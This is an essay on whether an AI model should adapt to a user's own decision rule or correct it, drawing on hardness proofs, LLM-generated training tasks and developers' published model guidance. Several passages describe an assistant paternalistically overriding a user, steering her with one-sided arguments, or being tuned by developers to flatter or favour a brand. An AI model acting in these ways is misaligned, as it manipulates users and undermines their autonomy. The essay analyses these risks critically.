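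Choosing rules that fit an environment may be too hard for any computer. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, raise this objection to theories of the human mind, but it applies to software too. They describe an environment as a list of situations, each with some events, such as a stranger's smile, and some satisfactory actions. A toolbox is a set of fast-and-frugal trees plus a rule for choosing among them. The toolbox's ecological rationality is the proportion of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action.

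The task is to find a toolbox of limited size that reaches some minimum score. With 40 possible events and 10 actions, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ possible toolboxes, more than there are elementary particles in the universe.

A clever method can make many searches that large easy by skipping most of the candidates, but Rich and colleagues prove that this one is NP-hard. So a fast method that always worked would also give fast solutions to a large family of difficult problems. Like most computer scientists, they assume that no such method exists. Without one, the number of steps may double with each added event. At a billion steps a second, the search would then take about 36 years with 60 events and 40 trillion years with 100.

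The problem stays hard even if a good toolbox is certain to exist, if there are only two actions, or if the minimum score is low. It also stays hard if the environment changes one small step at a time, because a small change can require a completely different toolbox.

But an assistant rarely has to solve this problem. It has one user's rule and one kind of question, and it can easily test the rule by running it on known cases, counting the right answers, and doing the same for a few alternatives. The objection applies more to a developer who hopes to train an assistant that picks a good rule for every user and every question, since no practical method can guarantee this for all environments. Rich and colleagues accept that their proofs may depend on unlucky combinations of conditions, and want researchers to look for the conditions that make the search manageable.

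Their result also counts against adapting by default. Rich and colleagues show that neither evolution nor experience can be expected to produce rules that suit people's surroundings without some further condition that nobody has yet identified. They add that in the best-known successes of simple heuristics, researchers chose both the task and the environment. An assistant therefore needs evidence about whether the user's particular rule suits the situation.

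### Learning what the user's environment is like

The assistant needs known cases like the user's to test a rule, and it often has none. It may not know how hard the buyer's water is or which brands the repairers in her town can fix.

Language models may be able to fill part of this gap. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate about 10,000 everyday classification tasks. The model first generated the cues, such as the sodium, fat and protein in a food as signs of whether it is healthy, and then examples with the right answers. As in a collection of real datasets, a few cues provided most of the information about the right answer, cues overlapped to very different degrees, and a simple weighted sum of the cues was usually enough to tell the categories apart.

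In about 10,000 further tasks, one quantity predicted another, and roughly 75% of the relationships were straight lines, most of them rising. The researchers trained one neural network on these tasks and another on relationships that other researchers had specified by hand. When people extended a curve beyond the data they had seen, the first network predicted what they drew more accurately (a mean squared error of 0.022, against 0.042 for the second). So people's expectations seem to match the statistics of the invented tasks fairly well.

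Whether a few cues dominate and how much they overlap also determine if one good reason is enough. An assistant could therefore invent a thousand pairs of dishwashers with realistic brands, guarantees and repair histories, apply the buyer's rule to them, and use the share of right answers as a first estimate of u.

Jagadish and colleagues wanted to explain human learning and did not test whether such estimates lead to good advice. Invented tasks that look realistic on average can still be wrong about dishwashers. If a model wrongly rates brand A as reliable, that error will affect both the cases it invents and its recommendation, so u and s will both be wrong and the test will not reveal it. Invented cases are useful where there are no records, but asking the buyer one question about her water could help more than inventing another thousand cases.

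### Who decides what counts as success

The buyer may prefer brand A because it employs people in her town. If so, she isn't choosing by the machine's lifespan, and an assistant that judges her rule by lifespan will correct her when she hasn't made a mistake. Rich and colleagues describe the standard of ecological rationality as success "by our own lights". By that standard, the buyer decides what she is trying to achieve, and an assistant that isn't sure of her goal can ask her.

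Asking the user doesn't always settle whether to adapt or correct, because a person's goals can conflict. She may want the cheapest machine today and wish in three years that she had bought a better one. An assistant that puts her future wishes first risks paternalism (overriding a person's choice for her own good). It can leave the choice to her by telling her that the cheapest machine costs £40 more a year to run, instead of dropping that machine from the list.

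An assistant that keeps the machine on the list but gives her twenty arguments against it is harder to judge. She is still free to buy it, but current models are persuasive enough that this freedom may not mean much. The assistant is steering her if it would have been less ready to mention the running costs had they favoured the cheap machine, and a designer can check for this.

The developer's interests can also affect the test. A company that loses subscribers whenever its assistant disagrees with them has a reason to set c too high, while one that earns money from brand A has a reason to set c too low for users who prefer brand B. If developers published how they weigh these costs, outsiders could check whether developers are counting the user's costs or their own.

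### What developers tell their models

Developers already give their models written instructions about autonomy, disagreement and manipulation. OpenAI (2025) publishes its instructions as the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe, and forbids using its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. The instructions range in authority from root rules, which nobody can override, to guidelines, which a user can override implicitly, for example through the context of her request. OpenAI prefers to make as many instructions as possible guidelines, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". A buyer who says she wants to choose by brand and skip the specifications should therefore usually get her way.

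On disagreement, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters when a user's rule is sensible but rests on a mistake, such as the belief that brand A still makes its own machines.

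Anthropic, the developer of Claude, relies more on the model's judgment. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules because judgment can adapt to new situations, though it accepts that this makes the model less predictable and harder to evaluate. It considers firm rules most justified where mistakes would have severe consequences, where the model's judgment may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage people to manipulate the model. A third-party guide, also called *Claude's Constitution*, lists honesty without manipulation or "epistemic cowardice" among the principles in Anthropic's document. Epistemic cowardice means giving a vague answer to avoid disagreeing with the user.

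OpenAI's ranking mainly determines who may change the assistant's behaviour, so it helps when a user asks not to be second-guessed. Anthropic's conditions help decide which cases need a fixed rule. By those conditions, an assistant could use its judgment about the restaurant but should follow a firm rule about chest pain. A firm rule would also suit claims that only the seller supports, because sellers would gain less by writing text to influence the model. Under either approach, the model still has to estimate how good the user's rule is and how likely its own answer is to be right.

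Written instructions also don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's instructions. To cover adapting and correcting, such tests would need pairs of conversations in which the user's rule stays the same and only the facts about the brand change.
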